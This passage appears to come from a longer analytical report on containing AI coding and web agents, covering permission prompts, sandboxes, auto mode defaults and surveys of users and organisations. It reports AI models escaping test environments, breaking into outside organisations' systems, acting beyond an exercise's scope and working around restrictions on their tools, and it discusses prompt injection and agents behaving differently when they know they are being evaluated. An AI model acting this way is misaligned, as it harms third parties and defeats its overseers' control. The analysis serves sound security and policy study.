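These figures predate August 2026, when Anthropic began making auto mode the default. Auto mode suspends such broad rules, but they stay in the settings file and apply again when the user switches to another mode.

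None of this measures containment directly, because prompts and sandboxes are separate settings. Suppose one programmer bypasses every prompt but runs Claude Code in a container that holds a single project and no passwords. Another leaves the prompts on but runs the agent directly on a laptop with the sandbox off and approves nearly every request. Only the first programmer counts toward the 25%, even though that programmer's agent is contained and the second's isn't.

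So the share of interactive sessions that began with all prompts bypassed and no sandbox could be anywhere from near zero to 25%. Sessions that started in the normal mode may also have run with few prompts and no sandbox if the user had a broad rule.

Even these imperfect figures are missing for web agents. Useful data would include how often Claude for Chrome users choose "Always allow actions on this site", and whether they choose it for a recipe site or for their mailbox.

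### Permissions that come with a shared project

Some of a coding agent's settings are stored in the project it works on, so anyone who downloads the project gets them too. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined these settings files in 3,171 public GitHub projects, using scans from September 2026. The researchers found 9,295 candidates through GitHub's topic labels, project descriptions that mentioned agent settings, thirty curated lists, and plug-in marketplaces. They then removed duplicates, failed scans, and projects with few or no agent components.

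This method over-represents projects that advertise their agent tools, so the percentages don't describe GitHub as a whole. Private company projects may be quite different.

Of the 3,171 projects, 2,660 were "setups" that combined at least two kinds of agent component. The other 511 were collections of skills, which are packaged instructions for particular tasks, sometimes with scripts.

| What the files declared | Setups |
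|---|---|
| Permission to run any shell command, or broad use of a program that can run code | 67 (2.5%) |
| A skill that approves a broad set of tools in advance | 101 (3.8%) |
| At least one of these | 165 (6.2%) |

The paper's headline figure is higher, at 15.4% of setups, mostly because it includes 260 setups that install an outside tool without locking it to a specific version. This flaw is unrelated to permissions, but it could let a later and possibly malicious version replace the tool.

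Even 6.2% is small compared with Anthropic's figures, but the two sources don't contradict each other, because programmers usually keep their personal rules in files they don't publish, and most of the setups had no component that could contain such a rule. Among the 533 setups with settings or hooks (scripts that run at fixed points in the agent's work), 12.6% granted broad permission to run commands.

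A permission in one of these files may never take effect, for several reasons:

- **The agent makes exceptions.** The scanner first flagged rules that allowed every use of `find`, a file-search program that can also delete files and start other programs. Claude Code doesn't automatically approve those uses under such a rule, so Kapner and colleagues removed 62 findings. A second program, which they had written to check the first, had made the same mistake.
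- **The agent's maker changes the rules.** Since version 2.1.257, Claude Code has ignored a project's own setting to bypass all prompts.
- **The permission expires.** In Claude Code, a skill's advance approval ends when the user sends the next message.
- **Something else overrides it.** The user may have a rule that forbids the command, an administrator may have a stricter policy, or a sandbox may block what the command tries to do.
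- **Nobody uses it.** A user may never load the skill, or may load it in an agent that reads the field differently.

The last point matters because skills are popular. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that 26.6% of people using OpenAI's Codex use skills. It is unknown how many of those skills carry broad permissions or whether Codex would honour them. Kapner and colleagues measured only declarations and did not run any of the agents.

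### Why programmers grant or refuse permission

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners about their reasons. They interviewed 18 between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 who were recruited more widely, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. All had used AI agents, mainly for coding. They were unpaid volunteers, and just over half of the survey respondents worked in Sweden or Brazil. The results are self-reported, and the researchers did not observe anyone at work.

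Of the respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. The share who read carefully is probably lower than reported, given how many dangerous commands Anthropic's paid testers approved. A third of respondents admitted they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that with prompts on, "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

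| More likely to grant if | Share | Would never grant | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent only reads | 98.1% | Access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| It runs in a controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% | Access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| The access has clear limits | 81.3% | Administrator rights | 56.1% |
| They trust the tool or its vendor | 57.0% | Deletion | 23.4% |

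Two-thirds of respondents (67.3%) were also less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task. If a coding agent is fixing a test, a request to read the test file seems normal, but a request for the user's browser history does not.

The answer about isolation supports the guess that some of Claude Code's promptless sessions run in a sandbox, though we can't tell from it how many do. Three of the interviewees said they pay less attention when the agent works in a controlled environment. Paying less attention is reasonable if the danger is damage to files, which the sandbox limits, but not if the danger is a leak and the sandbox has open internet access, as Docker's experimental one does by default.

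The near-unanimous preference for read-only access has a similar weakness, because read-only access suits an offline coding agent better than a web agent, which can leak what it reads.

These answers are hardest to apply to web agents when it comes to email. Most respondents would never let an agent into their email, but 11.2% of the agent queries in Yang and colleagues' study of Perplexity's Comet browser took place on email services. Programmers may see no reason for a coding agent to read their mail, whereas many people use a web agent for that purpose. People who would never give an agent access to their email are also unlikely to appear in the Comet data as email users. A study that asked web-agent users the same questions and then checked their settings could distinguish between these explanations, but there doesn't seem to be one.

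About half the respondents (50.5%) said they set limits before the agent starts, and 40.2% said they let it run with little monitoring. Respondents could choose several answers, so some may do both, as a sandbox is meant to allow. When asked what they wanted from their tools, 56.1% chose finer control over permissions or resources. One wrote that if they could confine the agent to chosen folders and tools, they wouldn't have to watch it constantly.

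Permission prompts also give users less control than they may expect. One interviewee refused several of Codex's requests while fixing a bug. Codex stopped asking but carried on working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Refusing one command doesn't stop an agent from reaching the same result another way, although the agent may well find a harmless alternative. A sandbox without the relevant files or network access blocks every route to that result.

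Prompts are even harder to handle when a user runs several agents in parallel. Johnston and colleagues, who worked for OpenAI, report that more than 10% of Codex users manage at least three agents at once at some point each week. These users have to interrupt one job to judge a request from another agent, and they may remember little of what that agent was doing.

Experience may also not teach users to be more careful. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) described different failures to 73 experienced agent users. Fewer participants had encountered exposure of sensitive information than any other failure. They also thought that the most severe failures were the hardest to notice. Someone who loosens their settings will therefore probably see no harm for months, either because nothing has leaked or because they haven't found out.

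### Gartner's advice to block AI browsers

The evidence on administrators does concern web agents, but most of it is advice. In December 2025, the analyst firm Gartner published *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*, in which it told security chiefs to block all AI browsers "in the foreseeable future" (quoted in Alger, 2025, *Should Organizations Block AI Browsers?*). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*, the dangers Gartner had in mind included prompt injection, stolen credentials, costly mistakes in corporate purchases, and employees having the browser complete their security training for them.

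Gartner also objected that the default settings favour user experience over security. An administrator could change those defaults, for example by limiting the browser to approved sites. Blocking the browser completely is simpler to enforce, but it also prevents low-risk tasks, such as comparing laptops on public pages.

There seems to be no independent count of how many organisations block AI browsers, restrict them to approved sites, or allow them freely, so it is unknown whether they followed the advice. The University of Hong Kong's data protection office passed on the warning in mid-December 2025 (HKU, *Gartner*, 2025), but this doesn't show that the university blocked anything.

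One figure does describe actual use. AllMind AI's *Keep AI browsers out of your enterprise, warns Gartner* reports that the security vendor Cyberhaven found at least one user of ChatGPT Atlas in 27.7% of organisations, and in 67% of those in the technology sector. Because a single user is enough for an organisation to count, these percentages can be high even when few people use Atlas. If one person in 3,000 had tried it, a company of 1,000 people would have about a 28% chance of having at least one user. The figure also appeared alongside Gartner's advice, so it doesn't cover what happened afterwards, and it doesn't separate approved use from unnoticed use.

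The research firm Omdia ran a better-timed survey of 400 IT and security staff in North America for *Browser Management and Security* (Knuth and Grady, 2026). According to MacTech (2026), the fieldwork took place in December 2025 and January 2026, when Gartner's advice was circulating. However, the question on which browsers organisations support is poorly suited to this purpose, because it listed only Chrome, Edge, Safari and Firefox by name and put all others into one category. For that category, 12% of respondents said their organisation formally supported such a browser, 4% said one was in use without support, 45% said it was either not in use or blocked, and 39% didn't know.

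Even if every "other" browser were an AI browser, the 45% would include both organisations that had blocked AI browsers and organisations where nobody wanted one. The 39% may be more useful, since administrators who don't know which browsers are in use can't enforce much of a policy on them. Parallels, which sells browser security products, paid for this edition of the results.

### Why a block on browsers misses some agents

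The products have also changed since Gartner gave its advice. An organisation that banned Atlas and Comet by name in December 2025, and did nothing else, would have missed both OpenAI's Chrome extension and Google's own agent in Chrome. Security Boulevard's *Gartner's AI Browser Ban* (2025) objected more broadly at the time, calling a ban futile because the technology had already spread throughout companies.

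Administrators can also restrict agents through browser controls. In Omdia's survey, 87% of organisations managed, monitored or restricted browser extensions, and two-thirds allowed only approved ones. An approved-only rule would stop employees from installing an agent's extension without permission. It would not block an agent built into Chrome, a browser that 88% of the organisations formally supported, so administrators would have to turn that agent off separately.

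Personal devices are another gap. On average, respondents estimated that 32% of users at least occasionally open company applications on devices the organisation doesn't manage. A block on office laptops wouldn't stop those users from running a web agent at home while signed in to their work accounts. The organisation could instead refuse access from such devices, as 15% did, but it would lose the work people do on them.

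Surveys about AI in general are a poor substitute for the missing data. *Securing AI Usage Starts in the Browser* (Knuth, 2026), a Google-commissioned paper based on the same survey, reports that 92% of organisations let employees use public generative AI applications. But letting an employee ask a chatbot for a summary is a much smaller step than letting an agent act in that employee's accounts.

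### What organisations say about agents in general

Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 IT leaders in May and June 2025, before Atlas came out. Three-quarters were at least piloting some kind of AI agent, but only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous ones. The question covered agents from office assistants to customer-service software, so the result indicates general caution about autonomy but doesn't measure attitudes to browsing agents specifically.

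In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 53% of respondents said their agents act alone on low-risk tasks while people review riskier actions. Another 24% keep a person involved in most tasks, and 13% reported fully autonomous agents. When an agent exceeds its scope, 38% require a person's approval, 24% require a log entry, and 11% block the action automatically.

The last figure covers only what happens after an agent oversteps, and it suggests that few organisations rely on automatic enforcement at that point. Some may have set limits that prevent overstepping, which the question doesn't capture. The respondents were also describing policies they are responsible for, and nobody checked what their agents could actually do.

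Employees often don't know of any policy on using AI at work. Quasa's *Survey* (2026) summarises a July 2026 SurveyMonkey poll of 1,686 workers and students in the United States. Of the workers, 55% said their employer had no official AI policy, while 29% used AI daily. Some of those employers may have a policy that their staff haven't read, but many workers who start using a web agent would still have no rule in mind about which accounts it may enter.

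Security vendors have produced more surveys, but these are weak evidence because the vendors profit from worry about agents. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Security chiefs hit brakes on risky agentic AI roll-out* (IT Brief UK) that the vendor Apono had a research firm survey 250 senior security professionals in December 2025. Of these, 98% said security and data concerns had affected their agent projects, but an added review step was enough to count. Only 21% reported significant delays or a reduced scope.

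Other vendors' surveys suggest that organisations have too little control over their agents. In Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), which the vendor AvePoint commissioned, 21.1% of organisations could not account for unsanctioned agent activity. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* reports that fewer than half of more than 300 security executives could confidently say where their agents were and what they could access. The findings are compatible, because an organisation can slow its official projects while employees use other agents unnoticed. The vendors have a commercial interest in both findings, since both are reasons to buy security software.

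### Companies that chose one setting for everybody

The named cases with useful detail again involve Claude Code. The health company Garner Health used Anthropic's central settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees. This replaced hand-maintained lists of allowed commands, which set fixed limits, with a check that can make mistakes.

Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing permission checks. Auto mode made engineers safer if they would otherwise have run the agent without checks, but it may not have if they would have used a sandbox. Anthropic doesn't report how many of Gusto's engineers were doing either.

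About 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May included at least one action that auto mode blocked. Anthropic calls this evidence that the check is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks", but false alarms alone could explain the figure. In Anthropic's test from March, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, if errors are independent, a session with only 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one wrong block. Someone would have to read a sample of the blocked actions to find out how many were blocked wrongly.

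Anthropic also names Adobe, where a team uses auto mode to build and check web pages, and the self-driving company Nuro, whose research agents work overnight. Permission prompts can't work well at Nuro overnight because nobody is awake to answer them, so the alternatives are an automatic check, a sandbox, or both.

Anthropic picked these four customers to illustrate an announcement, so they aren't a fair sample. It gives no before-and-after figures on harm for any of them. The examples do show that an administrator can replace hundreds of individual choices with one. Administrators can also set a different default or turn auto mode off. When Anthropic changed the default for individuals and small teams in August 2026, it initially left auto mode optional for Enterprise customers so their administrators could review it.

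### What product companies document

Users and administrators choosing between agents have to rely largely on what the companies behind them publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected this information for 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. Five were mainly agents that operate a browser or a device, 12 were chat products with tools, including Claude Code, and 13 were platforms on which companies build agents for office work.

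A sandbox or virtual machine is documented for 9 of the 30 agents, mostly developer tools and browser agents. No documented guardrails of any kind were found for another 9. For 7 of the 13 office platforms, the documentation covers guardrails that customers can set up but not sandboxing, which leaves the administrator responsible for containment.

These numbers count documented protections. The researchers read public material and tried some demonstrations, but did not test how the agents behaved. They recorded "None" when they had confirmed that a feature was absent and "None found" when they had found no information. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four companies sent substantive comments. If the documents were accurate, at least nine agents had a sandbox, and the true number could be much higher.

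Staufer and colleagues found no documented sandboxing or containment for Comet beyond defences against prompt injection, and no safety evaluation specific to the agent. They describe it as running on its own once the user submits a request, with little opportunity to intervene. ChatGPT's agent, by contrast, ran on a remote virtual computer and asked for approval before sensitive steps such as paying.

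When Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested Comet a few weeks later, its agent could not read tabs from other sites and would not type into password fields. Perplexity may have added these limits in the meantime, or may have had them all along without describing them anywhere the researchers looked.

Documentation can also overstate an agent's protections. A reader of the documents would have rated Atlas above Comet because of Atlas's Watch Mode, but that mode made no difference on the two sites Willison tried.

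In June 2026 the AI Agent Index website still presented the 2025 edition as its latest, and no newer one seems to have appeared. The index therefore covers Atlas but not the products that replaced it. An administrator choosing a web agent now would learn more from an afternoon of tests with a dummy account, a few frames from other sites and a harmless prompt injection than from the index.

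## Whether containment survives commercial pressure

Any test of a web agent soon goes out of date, because companies keep changing what their agents can reach and which actions need approval. Under commercial pressure for speed and convenience, these changes could follow any of three patterns.

| Pattern | What happens to containment | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | Companies loosen one limit after another because users want more done | A company keeps a costly limit on by default, or tightens one without an incident or a court order |
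| Substitution | Automatic checks take the place of sandboxes and fixed lists | Users who adopt automatic checks keep their sandboxes, or companies return to fixed limits when the checks fail |
| Split | A few cautious customers get strict settings, and everybody else gets open access | Strict settings become the default for ordinary users, or cautious customers give them up |

More than one can be right, since a company may loosen its web agent in the same month that it tightens its coding agent.

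### How the defaults changed

| Date | Change | Effect on the agent's limits |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | People start using the agent in Perplexity's Comet, which works in their signed-in browser | Starting point |
| October 2025 | OpenAI launches Atlas, with logged-out mode as an option | Starting point |
| Late January 2026 | Google lets Chrome's agent type into pages | Looser |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI launches Lockdown Mode for organisations | Stricter, but optional |
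| About March 2026 | Anthropic previews auto mode in Claude Code, its coding agent | Fewer prompts, but optional |
| 4 June 2026 | OpenAI extends Lockdown Mode to personal and small-business accounts | Stricter, but optional |
| 9 August 2026 | OpenAI retires Atlas in favour of browsers that start without the user's sessions, and a Chrome extension that can use them | Mixed |
| 14 August 2026 | Anthropic starts making auto mode the default in Claude Code for individuals and small teams | Fewer prompts, and some broad permissions suspended |
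| 25 August 2026 | OpenAI lets Plus and Pro subscribers sign its cloud browser in to websites | Looser |
| Late October 2026 | Anthropic starts making auto mode the default in most Claude apps | Fewer prompts |
| November 2026 | Claude Code starts in auto mode on every plan; OpenAI lets its agent pay for purchases that the user approves | Looser |

No further change to these defaults seems to have followed by early December.

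OpenAI's newer web agents are more contained in some ways and less in others. The cloud browser that followed Atlas starts with no accounts open, but the browser in the new desktop app can download files, which Atlas's agent could not. Someone who compared only the starting settings from October 2025 and August 2026 would conclude that OpenAI had tightened access to accounts.

The cloud browser's history looks more like an erosion of containment. OpenAI first confined it to public pages, then allowed sign-ins with new protections for the login itself. OpenAI may have given in to impatient users, or it may have started with a strict limit because its safeguards weren't ready and relaxed the limit when they were. Attack figures from before and after 25 August could show which explanation is right, but OpenAI has published none.

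The cloud version of Codex is evidence that containment can survive commercial pressure. OpenAI still runs this coding agent offline by default, even though many users would like it to install packages. The limit may survive because much programming work doesn't require internet access, whereas a web agent could do nothing without it.

Lockdown Mode, which confines ChatGPT to cached pages and turns its agent off, fits the split best. OpenAI introduced it for a small set of highly security-conscious users and offered it only on its Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans. Less than four months later, it opened the mode to personal accounts and described it more broadly, as useful whenever someone would trade some functionality for stricter protection. The split is now between an open default and a strict setting that anyone can turn on, rather than between kinds of customer. To judge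 how much that matters, we would need to know how many people turn Lockdown Mode on and how many turn it off again the first time a task fails.

The "Elevated Risk" labels that OpenAI puts on features such as Codex's internet access are worth watching for the same reason. OpenAI plans to remove a label once it decides that security has improved enough for general use, but it has set no threshold. If it published attack tests when it removed a label, that would suggest the danger had fallen. Without them, outsiders couldn't tell whether the feature had become safer or only more popular.

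### What auto mode replaced

Anthropic announced the preview in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, where it called its existing default "purposefully conservative". It offered auto mode as a middle path for programmers who would otherwise skip permission checks. The company left the mode off by default in the desktop app and still recommended running the agent in an isolated environment.

About five months later, Anthropic made auto mode the default. The August announcement recommends that users personally review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to production systems, but it doesn't repeat the advice about isolation. Claude Code's sandbox is still off by default.

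The change did not loosen everybody's settings, however. Its effect depends on how a person worked before.

| Earlier habit | After the change to auto mode |
|---|---|
| Answered each prompt | Most prompts disappear, and a classifier judges the actions instead |
| Had a rule allowing every Python command | The classifier now judges those commands too |
| Had chosen to bypass all prompts | May get a one-time offer to switch, but can carry on as before |
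| Ran the agent in a separate container | The container still limits what the agent can reach |

Auto mode is stricter than the broad rules some people had, which is a gain because such rules were common in June. The new default helps people who bypass everything the least, though they are probably the most exposed.

Auto mode therefore replaced the approval prompt in the default settings, and an approval prompt is not containment. Showing that automatic checks are also displacing sandboxes would require the share of sessions that ran in a sandbox before and after August, which Anthropic hasn't released. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), written for Anthropic, gives some idea through its accounts of three customers. Garner Health dropped its hand-made lists of approved commands, which is consistent with automatic checks replacing containment. Gusto still routes its agents'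 connections to outside tools through a proxy with its own guards, and tightly limits the agents' permissions before auto mode checks anything. Nuro's engineers forbid the most dangerous commands outright.

Some users also restore limits where a mistake would embarrass them. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at Garner, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, uses auto mode for all his own coding but returns to manual review before the agent comments on a colleague's work. Anthropic selected these customers, and people who had abandoned auto mode would not appear in such an article.

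Anthropic's internal practice is mixed too. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists "sandboxing or auto-mode classifiers" among the controls on the company's most autonomous internal agents. The "or" suggests that Anthropic accepts a check in place of a sandbox for at least some work. The post also reports that Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. This strict limit fits the decision rule, because those clusters run the company's most valuable systems.

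Anthropic at first left auto mode optional for Enterprise customers, but this difference between large customers and the rest lasted for only one stage of the release.

The October extension may matter more for web agents. Anthropic announced that new sessions in "most Claude apps" would start in auto mode on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It did not list the apps, so it is unclear whether Claude for Chrome is included. All the test results in the announcement come from Claude Code. An agent that reads a mailbox and fills in forms faces different attacks and different ambiguous requests from one that edits code, so its error rates could be higher or lower.

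### The claim of 25% more output

Anthropic reports that at Team and Enterprise customers that adopted auto mode, the people who use it "ship about 25% more PRs". A PR (pull request) is a proposed change to a shared body of code. If auto mode caused the whole difference, a team of four using it would ship about as many PRs as a team of five without it.

People who adopt an optional feature early tend to be keener on the tool than those who don't, to use it for more of their work, and to have tasks an agent can finish alone. Zhou often has three or four sessions open at once. Someone like that would probably produce more pull requests than a cautious colleague, whatever the permission setting.

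Suppose, hypothetically, that heavy users of Claude Code complete ten pull requests a week, light users complete four, and auto mode has no effect on either group. If 60% of adopters and 35% of non-adopters are heavy users, adopters average 7.6 pull requests a week and non-adopters 6.1, a 25% difference that comes entirely from who adopts auto mode.

Anthropic doesn't say whether it compared adopters with other people or with their own earlier output. Comparing them with their own past would remove fixed differences between people, but gains from anything else that improved in the meantime, including better models, would be mistaken for gains from auto mode. Pull requests also vary in size, and each one needs a reviewer. Zhou once started an agent at 10 p.m. and had three pull requests by morning. If his colleagues spent the day checking them, the count overstates the team's gain.

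Anthropic could have used the change of default to measure the effect by moving a random half of its users to auto mode a month before the rest and comparing the two groups' output, including how many of their changes colleagues later reversed. It has not reported such an experiment.

Still, auto mode doesn't need a 25% gain to be better than prompts. It caught far more of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test with paid testers. If those results hold in ordinary work and auto mode saves any time at all, it is both safer and faster than asking the user.

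The harder comparison is with a sandbox, and the 25% figure is not relevant to it. Anthropic's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, leaving about one in six. Vorwerck reports that with auto mode, Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as under the previous default. These figures measure different things in different periods, but if they are roughly comparable, a programmer whose work stays inside one project could get most of auto mode's convenience from containment. Auto mode's remaining advantage is in work that needs the network or the rest of the computer, which includes nearly everything a web agent does.

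### Who gains and who bears the losses

The customers in Vorwerck's article explain why they wanted auto mode. Zhou doesn't want to "sit there and click approve all the time". Before auto mode came out, he had started building a substitute that approved routine actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, wanted to work as fast as he could without permission checks, but with less exposure to a bad prompt or an injection. Nuro's engineers hated approving commands one by one, but the company considered skipping permissions too dangerous for security and legal reasons.

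Anthropic similarly says it aims to balance users' wish not to be interrupted against the need to avoid harm. It also wanted to make it more practical to leave models built for long tasks running for hours. When it announced the new default, it stopped charging subscribers for the extra computation that the classifier uses. This helps both safety and adoption, because subscribers have one less reason to turn the check off or avoid the mode.

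Anthropic doesn't mention revenue as a motive, but it has a financial interest in the change because customers who pay by usage spend more on an agent that works all night than on one that stops at a prompt. It seems reasonable to infer that this made the change more attractive, though nothing in Anthropic's announcement shows that revenue was the deciding factor.

The losses mostly fall on users and third parties. Kunsman, who goes back to checking each action by hand when he works on production systems, told Vorwerck that "you're still responsible for what happens". Third parties may not find out. When Claude models broke into three organisations' systems during tests in 2026, the two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed.

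In the first section's invented example, containment is worthwhile if a successful attack costs more than about $22,000. Suppose the company that sets the default receives 10% of the value of completed work through its fees but bears only 1% of the loss from an attack. Because its share of the loss is a tenth of its share of the value, containment is worthwhile for the company only if an attack costs more than about $220,000. If it bore 10% of the loss, its threshold would also be about $22,000. A company can therefore weigh its own costs and benefits carefully and still choose a poor default, because the two shares differ.

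Competition probably widens the gap. A user whose agent refuses to book a table can try a rival's, and the first company may lose the whole subscription over one blocked task. I know of no company that has publicly admitted to loosening a web agent's limits because a competitor had. Anthropic has written that the AI industry in general needs processes to prevent a race to the bottom, so it evidently believes such pressure exists.

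But companies can also compete on safety. Anthropic advertised in its August announcement that its newest models in auto mode resisted injections better than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the equivalent check. Buyers can compare figures like these, which gives both companies a reason to improve them. The same comparison favours model training and automatic checks over containment, because a buyer who sees a 0% attack success rate may find no reason to give up utility for a sandbox.

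Large customers also push for both more and less containment. They want work done faster, but they have security teams and lawyers who can refuse a product. OpenAI gave administrators control over individual apps in Lockdown Mode because some critical work depends on those apps. Anthropic gave Enterprise administrators extra time and the power to lock a setting. Both companies gave large customers more control over the default, so those customers' employees may have ended up with more or less containment than other users.

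Liability would narrow the gap by moving losses back to whoever sets the controls. In advice to organisations that deploy agents, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler said the July disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic show that the risk is "no longer hypothetical", though they do not establish an industry pattern. A deployer would now find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen an agent breaking into someone else's system. That does not settle whether a court would hold the user, the employer or the company behind the model responsible, and the answer would affect defaults more than any security advice.

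### The labs' own failures in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic had every technical means of containing their own agents during tests, and both failed to.

| Disclosed | What happened | State of containment |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Several OpenAI models left a test environment and reached production systems at Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data | In place, but the software had a flaw nobody knew about |
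| 30 July | Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems | Missing, because a misunderstanding had left internet access open |
| 4 August | Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations | Deliberately open to the internet |
| 9 October | Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies | Open to the live web, with some limits on its tools |

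OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity evaluations, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company examined 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found that six had led to unauthorised access. The models had been told they had no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor its testing partner, Irregular, knew this was false.

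Six failures in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500. If failures were independent, a deployer who ran 1,000 tests would have a 96% chance of seeing none. Four of the six hit the same organisation, so they were not fully independent, which makes a small test even less likely to reveal the problem.

The rate was much higher in the August case. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, as was then its standard practice. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs (21%). We can't attribute the difference between the two rates to internet access alone, because the tasks and models also differed, but the difference does show how much any single figure for how often agents misbehave depends on the setting.

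Anthropic argued in September that such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to conduct a cyberattack. The October report weakens this reassurance somewhat. It covers internal use as well as evaluations, and *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) says the tasks involved finding things on the web. The false police tip was one of these cases. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins. It briefed the White House and notified each agency involved.

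In two of the four kinds of case that Anthropic lists, Claude worked around a restriction, either on a website's data or in its own browsing tool. This is a problem for containment that covers only one tool, because an agent that can't finish a task often looks for another route. In new guidance, Anthropic therefore asks outside testers to confirm that each exercise is solvable before they run it. Similarly, if a domain allowlist makes a web agent's task impossible, the agent may spend its time looking for gaps in the list.

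### What the labs gave up afterwards

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began. It then paused external tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It also halted higher-risk reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards) on unreleased models for several weeks. By 31 August the evaluations and most of the training had resumed, though some high-risk environments remained paused. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning.

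These pauses delayed both companies' most valuable work, so they are evidence that a lab will sometimes accept a delay for the sake of containment. Anthropic had made a much larger sacrifice earlier. In April, it began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features, because it expected its own agents and more capable models to increase its exposure. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer. This happened before the July disclosures, so it is evidence against the view that companies tighten security only after a public failure.

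The tests restarted with stricter defaults. Anthropic now asks partners who run cybersecurity evaluations to use a hardened sandbox without internet access, to verify this before every evaluation, and to have a monitor that can end a run. AISI no longer enables internet access by default.

In October, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that the suspension will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents. As of early December, Anthropic does not seem to have announced an end to the suspension, so it is probably still in place.

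No one seems to have published an estimate of how much the suspension of live tests hinders evaluation. An evaluation of web research can use saved pages, as Lockdown Mode does, but one that involves booking or filling in forms needs an imitation of each website. Imitations lack much of what makes the web difficult, such as unexpected login pages and forms that go to a real police department. Сизов reports that Anthropic considers its alignment training still insufficient for search and computer use. Live tests would be the best way to examine those skills, so the suspension makes it harder to find out whether new training has worked.

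Tests can give misleading results even when they look realistic. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations in production. All six models did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did, and a wrong explanation lowered its score. The study did not cover internet access, but if an agent's guess about the purpose of a task changes its behaviour, an obviously artificial website could distort the results in either direction.

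### Why products may not follow the tests

Containment returned in testing after the incidents, but product defaults kept moving toward less containment. Anthropic announced the switch to auto mode eight days after it disclosed the July break-ins, and the extension to most Claude apps 13 days after the October report. OpenAI allowed sign-ins in its cloud browser five weeks after it disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

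There are good reasons to treat the two differently. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reports that the July tests ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its public models, and the company says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. The models also had instructions to attack something. Someone who asks an agent to book a restaurant gives it neither the goal nor the freedom that made those runs dangerous.

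Removing live browsing from a product also carries a commercial risk that stopping an evaluation does not. Users lose a feature and many can switch to a competitor, whereas stopping an evaluation delays the lab's own work without immediately affecting customers. This risk would explain why a company that doesn't yet trust its agents on the live web during its own evaluations still sells agents that work there. That explanation is an inference, since no lab has given it as its reason for keeping product access open.

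The safeguards on public models explain less of the October cases. One of the models involved was Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had already released, and the false tip was submitted through an ordinary web form. There is no obvious reason why cyber safeguards that would have stopped a break-in would also stop a form submission. Anthropic's products may have other protections that would, but Anthropic would have to test them on live sites, or on very good copies, to be sure.

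The conditions for ending the restrictions suggest that Anthropic would replace fixed limits with checks on its agents once those checks are good enough. It will consider internet access in outside evaluations of unreleased models if it can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope. It tied the October suspension to control over its agents, and Сизов also describes the condition in terms of the company's confidence in its own control. If Anthropic restored live access only through narrow allowlists, that would be evidence that it had come to rely on containment itself.

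### When a website sets the limit

Websites as well as deployers can restrict a web agent. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity in a federal court in California over Comet's shopping agent. Amazon alleged that the agent entered customers' accounts without Amazon's permission and disguised itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a user should have the same access as the user, and that Amazon wanted people to keep seeing its adverts.

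In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction that barred the agent from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. She thought Amazon was likely to show that a customer's permission did not count as Amazon's permission. The appeals court put the order on hold later that month while it considered Perplexity's challenge. A later ruling may have changed this.

A limit like the one Amazon placed on Perplexity's agent can survive commercial pressure because the website imposing it has commercial reasons to do so. Amazon cited its customers' security, but it also earns money from adverts and recommendations that an agent can skip. Perplexity can't remove the limit to please its users, the way OpenAI did with its cloud browser, and individual users can't turn it off.

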